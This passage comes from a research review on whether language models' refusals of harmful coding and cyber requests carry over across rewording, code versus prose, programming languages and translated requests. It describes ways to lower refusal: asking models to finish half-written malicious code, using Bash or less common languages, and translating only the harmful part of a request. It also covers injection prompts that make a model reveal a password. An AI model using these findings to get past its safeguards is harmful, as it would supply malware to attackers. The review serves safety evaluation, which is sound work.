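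Harder problems caused more mistakes of both kinds. From the easiest contest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognized fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs that it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It was also more likely to accept a pair if the code looked alike, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty and whether the pair was equivalent. Some of the weaker models barely distinguished equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones. Mistral-7B accepted nearly every pair, so it scored perfectly on the equivalent ones.

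Newer models do better. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of programs in two invented programming languages. The first language used unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The second also reversed the conditions that control loops and decisions. The models gave the right verdict 96.2% of the time in the first language and 85.0% in the second. GPT-6.1-Sol was right every time in both. Every pair was equivalent, so these figures don't measure how often the models mistake different programs for equivalent ones.

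Wang, Miltner and Chen also asked the models to prove their answers in a form that software could check. On the first attempt, 56.4% of the proofs passed, while 90.6% of all verdicts were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol proved 94% of the pairs. Opus 5.5 proved 54.5%, which rose to 97.5% after feedback from the checker. Models can evidently reach the right verdict without a sound argument, though the strongest ones can usually supply one. It is therefore becoming less likely that the strongest models refuse unevenly because they fail to see that two programs do the same thing.

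### A prediction for refusal

The results on code suggest that refusal should carry over most easily when a reworded request keeps the original's text or structure, and least easily when it keeps only the function. Changing a request's punctuation resembles a Type 1 change, using synonyms resembles Type 2, and adding or dropping details resembles Type 3. Writing a new description of what the program should do resembles Type 4, such as asking for "the total of the numbers that leave nothing over when split into pairs" instead of the sum of the even numbers.

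Translating a request into a language the model knows well is closer to the Java copy, because the words change but the details and their order remain. If the analogy holds, a good German translation should reduce refusals less than a fresh description in English. This fits the small differences between English and German in PolyRefuse and the larger drop in refusals in RMCBench when malicious keywords were absent, but those studies used different models and requests.

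The prediction is only an analogy until someone tests it on refusals. A clone detector compares two programs, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse receives one request and can compare it only with what it learned in training. Refusal also doesn't require exact equivalence. A model can get a program's details wrong and still recognize its purpose, so the long C programs in EquiBench may be a poor guide. Encodings don't fit the order either, because an encoded request shares almost no text with the original but is identical to it once the model decodes it.

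A proper test would rewrite the same harmful requests and similar harmless ones at each level, then compare the generalization gaps. On the wording view, the gap should grow steadily as less of the original text survives. On the shared-concept view, it should stay small until the model no longer understands the request. Researchers would also have to check that every rewrite kept the original meaning. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found that three language models changed what the code did in 19% to 22% of their rewrites, despite instructions to avoid unsafe changes.

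### The same program for different purposes

Like the program that copies a folder every night, a program that lists every device on an office network could serve an administrator or an intruder. Both people could run exactly the same code, so even a perfect judge of equivalence could not distinguish the two uses.

The difficulty can be stated exactly. Let H(P, c) be the harm that program P does in circumstances c, which include who runs it, on whose computers, and with whose permission. If P and Q behave identically in every respect that matters, then

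$$H(P, c) = H(Q, c)$$

for any given c. Nothing follows about whether H(P, c₁) equals H(P, c₂) when the circumstances differ. Equivalence can show that a model should treat two forms of a request alike when they come from the same person for the same reason, but not whether it should refuse them.

Requiring programs to behave identically "in every respect that matters" is also stricter than most tests of equivalence. Sun and colleagues define equivalent programs as ones that give the same output for every input. By that definition, a program that adds the even numbers instantly is equivalent to one that takes up the whole computer for an hour before giving the same total, although the difference would matter to anyone sharing that computer.

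## Whether refusal carries over from prose to code

Researchers have compared how often models refuse to explain a program, write it, finish a half-written version or run a complete one. They usually frame the comparison as prose against code, and their results conflict. Models seem to refuse less often when asked to write a harmful program than when asked to discuss a harm, and less often when asked to finish harmful code than when asked to write it from a description. But they refuse more often when asked to run risky code than when the user describes the same operation in words and asks them to carry it out.

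### Sorting requests for code from requests for knowledge

Young and Moody's first prompt bank, which separates requests for code from requests for knowledge, draws on four collections that together contained 17,175 prompts. Language models wrote the 12,662 prompts in CySecBench, the largest collection. Many of those were general questions about security, so Young and Moody kept only the 1,820 with instructions such as "write" or "develop". They took the 320 plain requests from MalwareBench and left out the rewritten versions. They also included all 473 prompts from RMCBench and 520 from AdvBench, which made 3,133 prompts in all.

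The five judges were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, and a majority vote decided each label. The judges had to classify each prompt by the output the user wanted, not by its verb. For example, "create a program that sorts my photographs" is a request for code, but "create a plan for sorting my photographs" is a request for knowledge. The panel labelled 1,618 prompts as code and 1,515 as knowledge. Young and Moody released 1,554 of the code requests but only 388 of the knowledge requests, all of them from AdvBench.

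They measured agreement among the judges with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of judge pairs that agreed, averaged over the prompts. P_e is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. The 0.876 result covers only the 2,488 prompts that all five judges labelled. On the other 645, at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer.

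*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) presents a larger version of the bank, with 6,675 prompts from eight collections. The five new judges were models with downloadable weights or free access. Kappa fell to 0.767, which Young and Moody attribute to a more varied and difficult set of prompts. One judge, from NVIDIA, disagreed with the others more than they disagreed with each other, and kappa rises to 0.832 without it.

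| Collection | Prompts | Labelled code | Labelled knowledge | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 2 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| CySecBench (filtered) | 1,820 | 702 | 1,118 | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 406 | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 393 | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
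| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| JailbreakBench (coding part) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.956 | Too few prompts |
| All | 6,675 | 4,748 | 1,923 | 0.904 | 0.767 |

Four collections have a kappa just below zero, although the judges seldom disagreed about them. The MalwareBench figures are consistent with one judge dissenting on nine of the 320 prompts and the panel being unanimous on the rest. In a four-to-one vote, six of the ten pairs of judges agree, so the observed agreement (P_o) is 1 − 0.4 × 9/320, or 0.98875. Only nine of the 1,600 votes were for "knowledge", so the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is slightly higher, at 0.98881, and kappa is −0.006. Kappa is informative only for collections with a fair number of both kinds of request. Among those, the judges found CySecBench the hardest to sort.

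Young and Moody also compared the two panels, which gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both labelled. More than half of the disagreements involved 98 prompts that the later paper counts as undecided in the first round, although the earlier paper reported a majority for every prompt. Young and Moody take the high agreement as evidence that the distinction is real and not a quirk of one set of judges. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, and each had a version of Zhipu's GLM-5, although Young and Moody stress that the panels had no judge in common. Both panels also used the same instructions and eight examples, and no people labelled the prompts as a check. Models can evidently apply this definition consistently, but people might draw the line elsewhere.

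The labels don't record whether a request is harmful. About a fifth of the code requests (971 of 4,748) come from Scam2Prompt, which consists of ordinary-looking developer requests that never mention a malicious purpose. A model that answers one of them may produce code that includes the address of a scam site, but it hasn't missed a harmful purpose that it could have found in the request. Anyone who uses the larger bank to measure refusal should therefore report these prompts separately.

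### Refusing to discuss a harm but writing the program

The largest published difference between the two kinds of request appears in the review of test sets by Young and Moody. Thirteen models specialized for coding refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge, but they refused requests for harmful code less often. The difference ranged from 4.5 points in one model to 71.8 points in another. (The review's sentence is garbled and literally describes lower compliance with code requests, but the surrounding argument only makes sense if refusal was lower.)

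These figures come from the pair's companion study, which was unpublished when they cited it in 2026 and still appears to be. Without it, nobody else can check which models they tested, how they decided what counted as a refusal, or whether 71.8 points was typical.

The choice of prompts may account for part of the gap. Young and Moody prepared the 388 knowledge prompts in their first bank for this study, drawing all of them from AdvBench, which covers terrorism, fraud and much else. Most of the 1,554 code prompts concern malware. The review describes the two sets as matched, but the closest match in the first bank is between the 388 knowledge prompts and 129 code prompts also from AdvBench, which share their blunt style but often differ in subject. A model that refuses to plan a terrorist attack and then writes a dubious script may be reacting to the subject rather than to the difference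 between an explanation and a program. Safety-trained models also refused nearly all of AdvBench from the start, so a high refusal rate on its knowledge prompts is unsurprising.

The larger bank allows a better comparison because its CySecBench portion has 1,118 knowledge requests and 702 code requests, all about computer security and all produced by the same process. If coding models refused these code requests much less often than the knowledge requests, it would be harder to explain the gap by a difference in subject.

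The labelling accidentally produced a little more evidence. One of the new judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ran on a service that blocks some prompts before they reach the model. According to Young and Moody, the service consistently blocked 115 of the 520 AdvBench prompts (22.1%). It blocked one of the 473 from RMCBench and none of the 320 from MalwareBench. The filter seems to have been designed more for general harms than for malware. But its decisions don't show what the model itself would refuse, and letting a malware request through did no damage here because the judge only had to label it.

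Such a gap may arise because requests for code contain less evidence of harm. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, argue that this often happens in cybersecurity. A user can ask for a program that copies a folder every night and specify the folder, time and destination without giving a reason, whereas someone asking how thieves copy files has to mention theft. If this explanation is right, the model refuses less often because the code request is ambiguous, and more safety training on code might mostly increase over-refusal.

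On the wording view, the cause may instead be that safety data contain many refusals to discuss harmful subjects but few refusals to write software. Young and Moody say it is also plausible that the two kinds of request trigger separate refusal pathways inside a model. Neither prompt bank can test this, because the judges sorted the requests but no model answered them.

*Code as a Weapon* argues that coding models should refuse more reliably than chat assistants, because a harmful program may run as written, while a person still has to put an explanation to use. Young and Moody also want security knowledge to remain open for teaching and defence. A model that followed both recommendations would refuse requests for malicious code more often than requests for explanations, but the thirteen coding models refused requests for code less often. They refused nearly all knowledge requests, but this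 doesn't show that they would refuse defenders' questions, since few of the AdvBench prompts resemble those.

### Finishing code and running code

The models in RMCBench refused far less often when asked to complete or translate malicious code than when given a prose request. Later results for coding agents suggest the same pattern. Young and Moody report that the agents Saha and colleagues tested accepted 61% of RMCBench's prose requests, and that when given partly written malicious programs, the agents had an average success rate of about 71% with single-file code and 75% with code spread over several files. The form of the request may explain only part of the increase, because accepting a request and completing it successfully are different measures, and the programs also differed.

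The main test in *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured whether agents would carry out risky operations on a real computer system, inside an isolated container. The agents were more likely to reject an operation when the user supplied it as code than when the user described it in words.

The team began with 25 scenarios, 12 from earlier safety tests and 13 from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. For each scenario they prepared 30 short Python snippets, which they reviewed by hand and test-ran. GPT-4 translated the snippets for 20 of the scenarios into Bash. Language models then wrote a brief summary and a detailed description of each snippet. The 750 Python and 600 Bash cases, each presented as code, summary and description, gave 4,050 prompts. The team tested these on 19 models in three agent frameworks. A script then checked the system for the effects of the agent's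 actions, such as whether a file had been deleted, and recorded a rejection, a failed attempt or a success.

RedCode comes closer than RMCBench to measuring a generalization gap, because the same operation appears in every form. But the two benchmarks also test different tasks. In RMCBench, the user asks the model for malicious code, which may mean supplying only a few missing lines. In RedCode's main test, the user already has the code and asks the agent to run it on the machine it is working on, so a rejection protects that machine. Many of the operations are also careless rather than malicious. The agents rejected risky operations on the operating system more often than code with technical flaws, which suggests that they were partly judging the risk of immediate damage. A model that judges this risk well could still write malware for use elsewhere.

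Code may also make an operation more obvious than prose does. A script that clears out a downloads folder contains a command to delete the files, which an agent reading the script is unlikely to miss. If the user instead asks the agent to "free up some space", the deletion is only implied. A brief summary of a risky snippet could likewise omit the detail that would have made the agent cautious.

Missing detail can't be the whole explanation, though. *CIBER* (2026), a later test of agents that run code, compared code snippets with looser requests and with step-by-step descriptions of what the code does. Agents rejected 8.4% of the step-by-step descriptions, a lower rate than for the snippets. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time with these descriptions and 48.4% with snippets. *CIBER* attributes the difference to step-by-step instructions resembling ordinary programming tasks. If so, agents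 were reacting to the form of the request even when it contained all the relevant steps. However, the figures combine several attack methods, and Young and Moody excluded *CIBER* from their review because it measures resistance to manipulation more than refusal of plain malicious requests.

The conflicting results of RMCBench and RedCode therefore seem to stem more from the task than from the models or the year. Models rarely refuse to finish a harmful program, perhaps because most of the harm is already in the user's file and the missing lines may look innocent. They refuse more often when asked to run complete code whose effect is plain.

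A separate part of RedCode supports this reading. It gave agents 160 unfinished functions, each with a name and a short description, from eight malware families and asked the agents to complete them. Guo and colleagues found that agents built on stronger models, such as GPT-4, could be more likely to reject risky operations in the main test, which involved running code, but wrote more sophisticated and effective malware in this one.

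### Evidence on programming languages

Much less is known about whether refusal depends on the programming language. In RMCBench, refusal rates were highest for Python and zero for Bash, but the programs differed between languages. RedCode mostly avoids this problem because its Bash cases are translations that keep the names, files and effects of the Python originals, and the same scripts are used to check the outcome. Agents still rejected Python cases more often than Bash cases. RedCode leaves out five scenarios that did not work in Bash, so its overall rates for the two languages cover slightly different operations. Research from 2024 on bypassing safeguards also found that models refused less reliably in less popular programming languages.

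Bash is widely used, so a shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the RedCode result. System administrators often use Bash to move, change and delete files, so a deletion may look more routine there than in Python. A comparison of two languages can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of routine use. To do that, a researcher would need matched programs in several languages, some common and some rare, along with harmless programs that use the same commands.

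Research on code equivalence gives some reason to expect similar refusal rates in C++, Java and Python, since a strong model is unlikely to miss the harm in a program merely because it is in Java. But a model may recognize a harmful program and still write it. These three languages are also among the most widely used, so the expectation may not hold for less common ones.

Existing test sets are not organized to show whether refusal carries over from prose to code. Young and Moody classify them by kind of input, number of conversation turns and style of request, but not by programming language. Several of the largest sets consist of requests in prose.

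### Why refusal rates from different tests don't combine

In MalwareBench, refusal rates for plain malware requests vary widely between models. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests by hand, covering 29 functions in six areas, from stealing information to overloading a service. They reported that 29 models, with 350 million to 671 billion parameters, refused 60.93% of these requests on average. Their detailed results list only 12 models, which refused 61.12% on average. These 12 ranged from 81 refusals (25.31%) to 287 (89.69%), so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

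RMCBench has an almost identical average refusal rate, 60.80%, for prose requests with a malicious keyword. But the two tests used different requests, models and judges, and either average would change with a different group of models, so these figures don't show that models in general refuse about three-fifths of plain malware requests.

Young and Moody found the same problem throughout the field. In early May 2026 they searched five databases for public test sets that measure refusal of malicious code requests, and they later added one after its lead author emailed them. The final list has 13 sets, with reported sizes from 100 to 12,662. Even the sizes are hard to compare, because some teams count prompts while others count test cases or kinds of behavior. The smallest set, JailbreakBench, has only about ten entries on malware, so one answer can change a model's refusal rate on malware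 by about ten percentage points.

The sets also differ in how they present a request. Most send it all at once, but MOCHA spreads it over several turns, and others put the model inside an agent. Young and Moody merged the sets' malware categories into a list of 22 and found that spyware, ransomware and phishing each appear in at least seven sets, while attacks on firmware or the software supply chain appear in only one or two. Since refusal rates vary with the kind of malware, a model's score depends partly on which kinds the set includes.

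Mixing code requests with knowledge requests can by itself change a score. Suppose a model refuses 50% of code requests and 95% of knowledge requests, whichever collection they come from. With the labels from the first prompt bank, its overall refusal rates would be as follows.

| Collection | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Invented model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 50% |
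| CySecBench (filtered) | 695 | 1,125 | 78% |
| AdvBench | 130 | 390 | 84% |

The model behaves the same way each time but looks 34 points safer on AdvBench than on RMCBench. An average of the three scores would still depend on how many knowledge requests each team collected.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Some teams label responses with a language model, while others use a program that checks what the code did. None of the 13 sets comes with Fleiss' kappa, or a similar measure of agreement among several raters, for its refusal labels. The kappas from the prompt banks measure agreement about the requests, not about the models' responses.

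Li and colleagues did more checking than most, comparing the labels of possible AI judges with those three experts gave to 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80.3% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 69.3% and GPT-4o-mini 67.3%. On rewritten versions of the requests, the average refusal rate ranged from 40.68% to 63.20% depending on which model judged the responses. That 22.5-point range is slightly wider than the 21-point fall, from 60.93% to 39.92%, that the team reported as the effect of rewriting.

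Comparing two forms of request within one study is safer, because a judge that overcounts refusals will often do so for both forms, and the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel if the judge applies different standards to prose and code. For example, RMCBench's strict rule for judging code completions would widen the apparent gap between prose and code.

The same caution applies to model developers' own figures. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate in one cyber evaluation with ChatGPT-4's low rate in RMCBench doesn't show how far refusal has improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is a better comparison because it comes from the same evaluation as Astra's, but it can't show whether the improvement extends to requests to finish a half-written program.

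## Coding and cyber requests in languages other than English

A direct test of whether models also refuse harmful code requests in other languages would send a model the same requests in English and several other languages, then compare the refusal rates. The largest published tests come close to this but don't do it. Those that vary the language mostly cover general harms such as fraud and invasion of privacy, while those about hacking measure skill rather than refusal.

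### The safety institutes' tests in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), a group of government bodies that test AI models, published a summary of a joint exercise in February. The exercise included two separate tests, only one of which looked at safeguards. Together, they used 6,000 newly translated prompts, over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 cybersecurity tasks for agents.

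That test, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes began with 699 English prompts, of which 251 were attempts to get a model to disregard its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They used only part of the set for some languages. The institutes sent the prompts to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

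On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't identify which model was which. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. On privacy, the English score was lower than the best score in another language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These figures aren't refusal rates, because some prompts were harmless and a model could also give an acceptable answer without refusing.

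The five kinds of harm did not include malware. The closest was the group of 251 prompts, which the institutes adapted from CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity test from Meta. These prompts check whether a user can make a model ignore earlier instructions, for example to reveal a password. Scores were lowest in this group, at around 50% for at least one of the models in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. These scores may not tell us much about plain requests for harmful code, which don't try to override earlier instructions.

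The cyber test used only Mistral Large. The institutes gave it Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, and a second set of questions that France developed. Japan and South Korea supplied translations so the institutes could test whether the model's hacking skill changed with the language. The figure of 130,000 counts 13,000 prompts that the model answered ten times each. The model attempted each Cybench puzzle ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts in all.

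The institutes did not report refusal or success rates by language for either set, so the 130,000 prompts provide no evidence about the generalization gap.

### Agents in nine languages

A later exercise by the same network tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Only the second strand used the nine languages.

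In the cyber strand, two openly available models attempted Cybench and 79 easier puzzles from Intercode. They solved roughly a tenth of the Cybench puzzles and 57% to 68% of the Intercode ones. The institutes varied the models' instructions, tools, token budget and temperature (which controls how random the output is), but not the human language. The choice of puzzle set affected the results more than any setting they varied.

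Counting every task an agent leaves unfinished as a refusal can make the agent look more cautious than it is. One of the two models gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts under the standard instructions. In an example from Seah and colleagues, it stopped because it had run out of ideas, not because it objected to the task. A keyword search also found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files, in 40% of that model's failures and 13% of the other's.

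To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two different models 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Some of the fraud tasks, such as sending phishing emails, are close to harmful cyber requests. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the stronger model.

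On malicious tasks, the agent passed only if it refused outright, so the pass rate on those tasks is a refusal rate. The stronger model refused 56% of malicious fraud tasks in English and 48% in French, and 34% and 31% of malicious leakage tasks. There were only about 80 fraud tasks, malicious or not, so the eight-point gap amounts to at most about six tasks in a single run. When the French team read the records, they found similar requests that a model refused in English but not in French, and others where the reverse happened.

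In other tasks, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent passed if it didn't follow that instruction. Both models did better on these tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that reviewed the Farsi results found many more failed tool calls than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability improves. A similar problem could affect malware tests, since a model that can't write a working program from a Farsi request may look safe until its Farsi gets better.

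The institutes also had to decide what it means to translate a coding task, because programming languages use English keywords and many programmers name things in English whatever language they speak. They agreed to follow local practice. The Farsi translators, for example, left the names and descriptions of tools in English and translated the text that passed through them. Some tools failed because their translations didn't match those in the task. A refusal test on half-written programs would also make it hard to decide what counts as a translation, because most of the "translated" request might still be in English.

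### Translating one part of a request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each request into an asking part and an operation part and translated the two separately. In the harmless request "write a script that renames photographs by date", the asking part is "write a script" and the operation part is "renames photographs by date". Each part could be in English, Spanish or Chinese, giving nine versions of each request, and the remaining words stayed in English. Real requests may also mix languages, since Seah and colleagues note that Hindi speakers commonly mix in English when they discuss software.

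The team sampled 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which is also a collection of general harms. They kept the 190 requests for which all nine versions passed automatic checks. In October 2026 they sent each version once to each of four models. Two AI judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-flash, labelled the answers. The table gives the refusal rates based on Qwen's labels.

| Asking part | Operation part | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
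|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 96.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Spanish | English | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Chinese | English | 93.2% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| English | Spanish | 89.4% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| English | Chinese | 88.2% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 79.5% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 88.4% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 77.9% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 87.3% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 75.8% |
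| Spanish | Chinese | 85.7% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 79.5% |
| Chinese | Spanish | 88.8% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 74.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything in every version. For the other models, the refusal rate often depended on which part of the request was in another language. Mistral Small 4 refused about as often as in English when only the asking part was in Spanish, but its refusal rate was 12 points lower when only the operation part was. By Haiku's labels, the two Spanish versions differed by 13.7 points, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the lost refusals became harmful answers. Haiku labeled Mistral's answers unsafe for 22.6% of requests with a Spanish operation part and 11.6% of those with a Spanish asking part.

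Gemini showed a difference of about five points in both Spanish and Chinese, and so did DeepSeek in Spanish. After the correction, none of these three differences was significant with Haiku's labels, but the two Spanish ones were with Qwen's. DeepSeek's results barely changed in Chinese. One possible reason is that its Chinese developer used more Chinese safety data, but Zhou and colleagues did not examine any model's training data.

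The wording view predicts the direction of this effect, since the operation part contains the harmful words and "write a script" contains none. It doesn't explain its size as well, because Mistral still refused three-quarters of the requests when none of the harmful words were in English, and the other models refused more. A concept largely shared across English, Spanish and Chinese seems to fit these results better, though some models apply it less reliably outside English. However, separate safety training in each language could produce the same pattern, and all three languages are high-resource.

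The operation part is also longer than the asking part, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese against 6.1, so the models may have reacted to the amount of foreign text and not to its role in the sentence. Misunderstanding of the requests is a less likely explanation, because the difference was still 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese when Zhou and colleagues counted only the requests whose content Gemini could restate correctly.

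It is uncertain how much of this applies to harmful code requests. Of the 190 requests, 68 are labelled as cyber abuse, but the team reports no separate refusal rates for them and warns that the group labels are unreliable. The team also tested 50 harmless requests in all nine versions. The differences between translating one part and translating the other ranged from −8 to +6 points, and none was distinguishable from chance, so the study can't show whether refusal selectivity changed.

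### How measurement can create or hide a gap

Errors in translation or labelling can produce a gap as small as five points, or hide a real one of that size.

Translation can change the meaning of a request. The Cantonese reviewers in the institutes' exercise assessed answers under Canadian law, where the copyright on *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt about infringing it no longer described anything illegal. A model that answered this prompt would appear to have weaker safeguards in Cantonese. Machine translation into Cantonese also kept drifting into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it extensively.

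Automated checks on translation make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether each version kept the original meaning, and it wrongly marked 24 unchanged English copyright requests as having a different meaning. No copyright requests passed the checks, and only 3 of the 20 sampled requests about chemical and biological harms did. The results cover only the requests that passed, and translation may matter more for those that were excluded.

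The judge that labels the answers can be weaker in some languages too. Let R be the true refusal rate, a the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and b the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is then

$$aR + b(1-R)$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Japanese, and the judge makes no mistakes in English. In Japanese, it recognizes every refusal but also counts half of the other answers as refusals because they open with a warning. The measured Japanese rate is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 85%, so the 20-point gap is measured as 5 points. Now suppose the model refuses 90% in both languages, but the judge misses a fifth of the Japanese refusals because they are indirect. The measured Japanese rate is 0.8 × 0.90 = 72%, which is 18 points below the English rate even though the true rates are equal.

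Vij and colleagues found that the most common reason AI and human labels disagreed was that the AI judge accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. They also report that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite. The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages, so a judge can apparently be unreliable even in a widely used language.

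Judging agents is even harder. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the tests on agents, the two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that AI judges often overestimate how well models do in low-resource languages, and that many researchers rely on a single judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers need to check both the judge and its instructions in every language they use.

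Irrelevant answers are a different problem, because even a perfect judge needs a rule for scoring them. Suppose a model refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests in English and answers the other 15. In Telugu it refuses 60 and gives 15 usable answers and 25 that are garbled or off topic.

| Rule for the 25 irrelevant answers | Telugu refusal rate | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as compliance | 60% | 25 points |
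| Count them as refusals | 85% | 0 points |
| Leave them out | 80% (60 of 75) | 5 points |

The number of usable harmful answers is 15 in both languages, whichever rule the researcher picks. It is safest to report all three kinds of answer separately. Gemini returned no text for only 10 of the requests that Zhou and colleagues analysed, but counting these as non-refusals would have inflated its two differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

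The next table compares the precautions in the tests that measured safety by language. It omits the two cyber strands, which did not report refusals by language.

| Study | Translation | Judges | Irrelevant or failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Native speakers checked it, but did not adapt every prompt to local circumstances | Human labels took priority over those of the AI judge | An acceptable answer had to be relevant; reviewers could mark odd cases "N.A." |
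| Seah and colleagues | Native speakers checked it, but some tasks and tools did not match | People set the pass rates; two AI judges served as a comparison | Reviewers recorded nonsense and invented content, but "N.A." cases stayed in the total and lowered the pass rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Automatic checks only | Two AI judges, compared with people on 185 answers | Blank answers left out; understanding tested for Gemini only |

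In the human check by Zhou and colleagues, Haiku's refusal labels matched the human labels for 182 of the 185 answers, and Qwen's matched for 183. Agreement on whether an answer was unsafe was a little lower, at 178 for Haiku and 177 for Qwen. But the sample contained only five or six answers for each model and version, too few to show whether either judge was less accurate in Chinese than in Spanish.

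### What developers recommend and what they report

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes what it considers sound practice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum acknowledges that tests of advanced cyber abilities are mostly in English, although many attackers use other languages.

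The Forum recommends writing tests from scratch in each language instead of translating English ones. The test writers should have both native fluency and cybersecurity expertise, a combination the Forum admits is scarce. It also recommends that developers check AI judges separately in each language, and report results by language, kind of harm and disagreement among raters instead of as one overall score. Because there are more than 7,000 languages, it suggests testing a small group thoroughly and setting a minimum standard for the rest. Tests of deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards need to cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language.

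The Forum also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, because failures in the model's refusals and in the product's classifiers need different fixes.

However, tests written from scratch can't measure a generalization gap, because the requests differ between languages. Developers also need good translations, like the two sets that Neuwinger and colleagues used. The English originals should separate requests for programs from requests for knowledge, as Young and Moody recommend.

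The Forum is mainly interested in how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, rather than in refusal. A model that refused less often in Telugu but wrote only broken programs might pass a test of this, even though its refusals could be unreliable.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, follow some of this advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model without the product's other safeguards. Its main safety results are broken down by type of harm, by age group (adult or younger), and by setting (chat or agent task), but not by language. They also give the share of safe responses rather than a refusal rate.

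Anthropic also distinguishes the model from the product in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did so less often with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website. It refused malicious coding requests about as often as those models. The card's summary doesn't break these findings down by language. Its contents page lists multilingual tests under capabilities, and none of the safety headings mentions language. Anthropic says the quality of the model's output varies by language, which is a good reason to publish refusal rates for each one.

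## Whether models miss the harm in less common languages or see it and comply

A refusal rate shows how often a model declines, but not why it answers the other requests. If a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. Fixing the first problem requires the model to learn more Amharic, while the second may need only a small adjustment.

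A model could recognize harm and still comply, because recognizing harm and refusing seem to be separate steps inside it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction in models' activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how it judged the instruction. Many studies use a single direction for both.

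### Refusal in 23 languages

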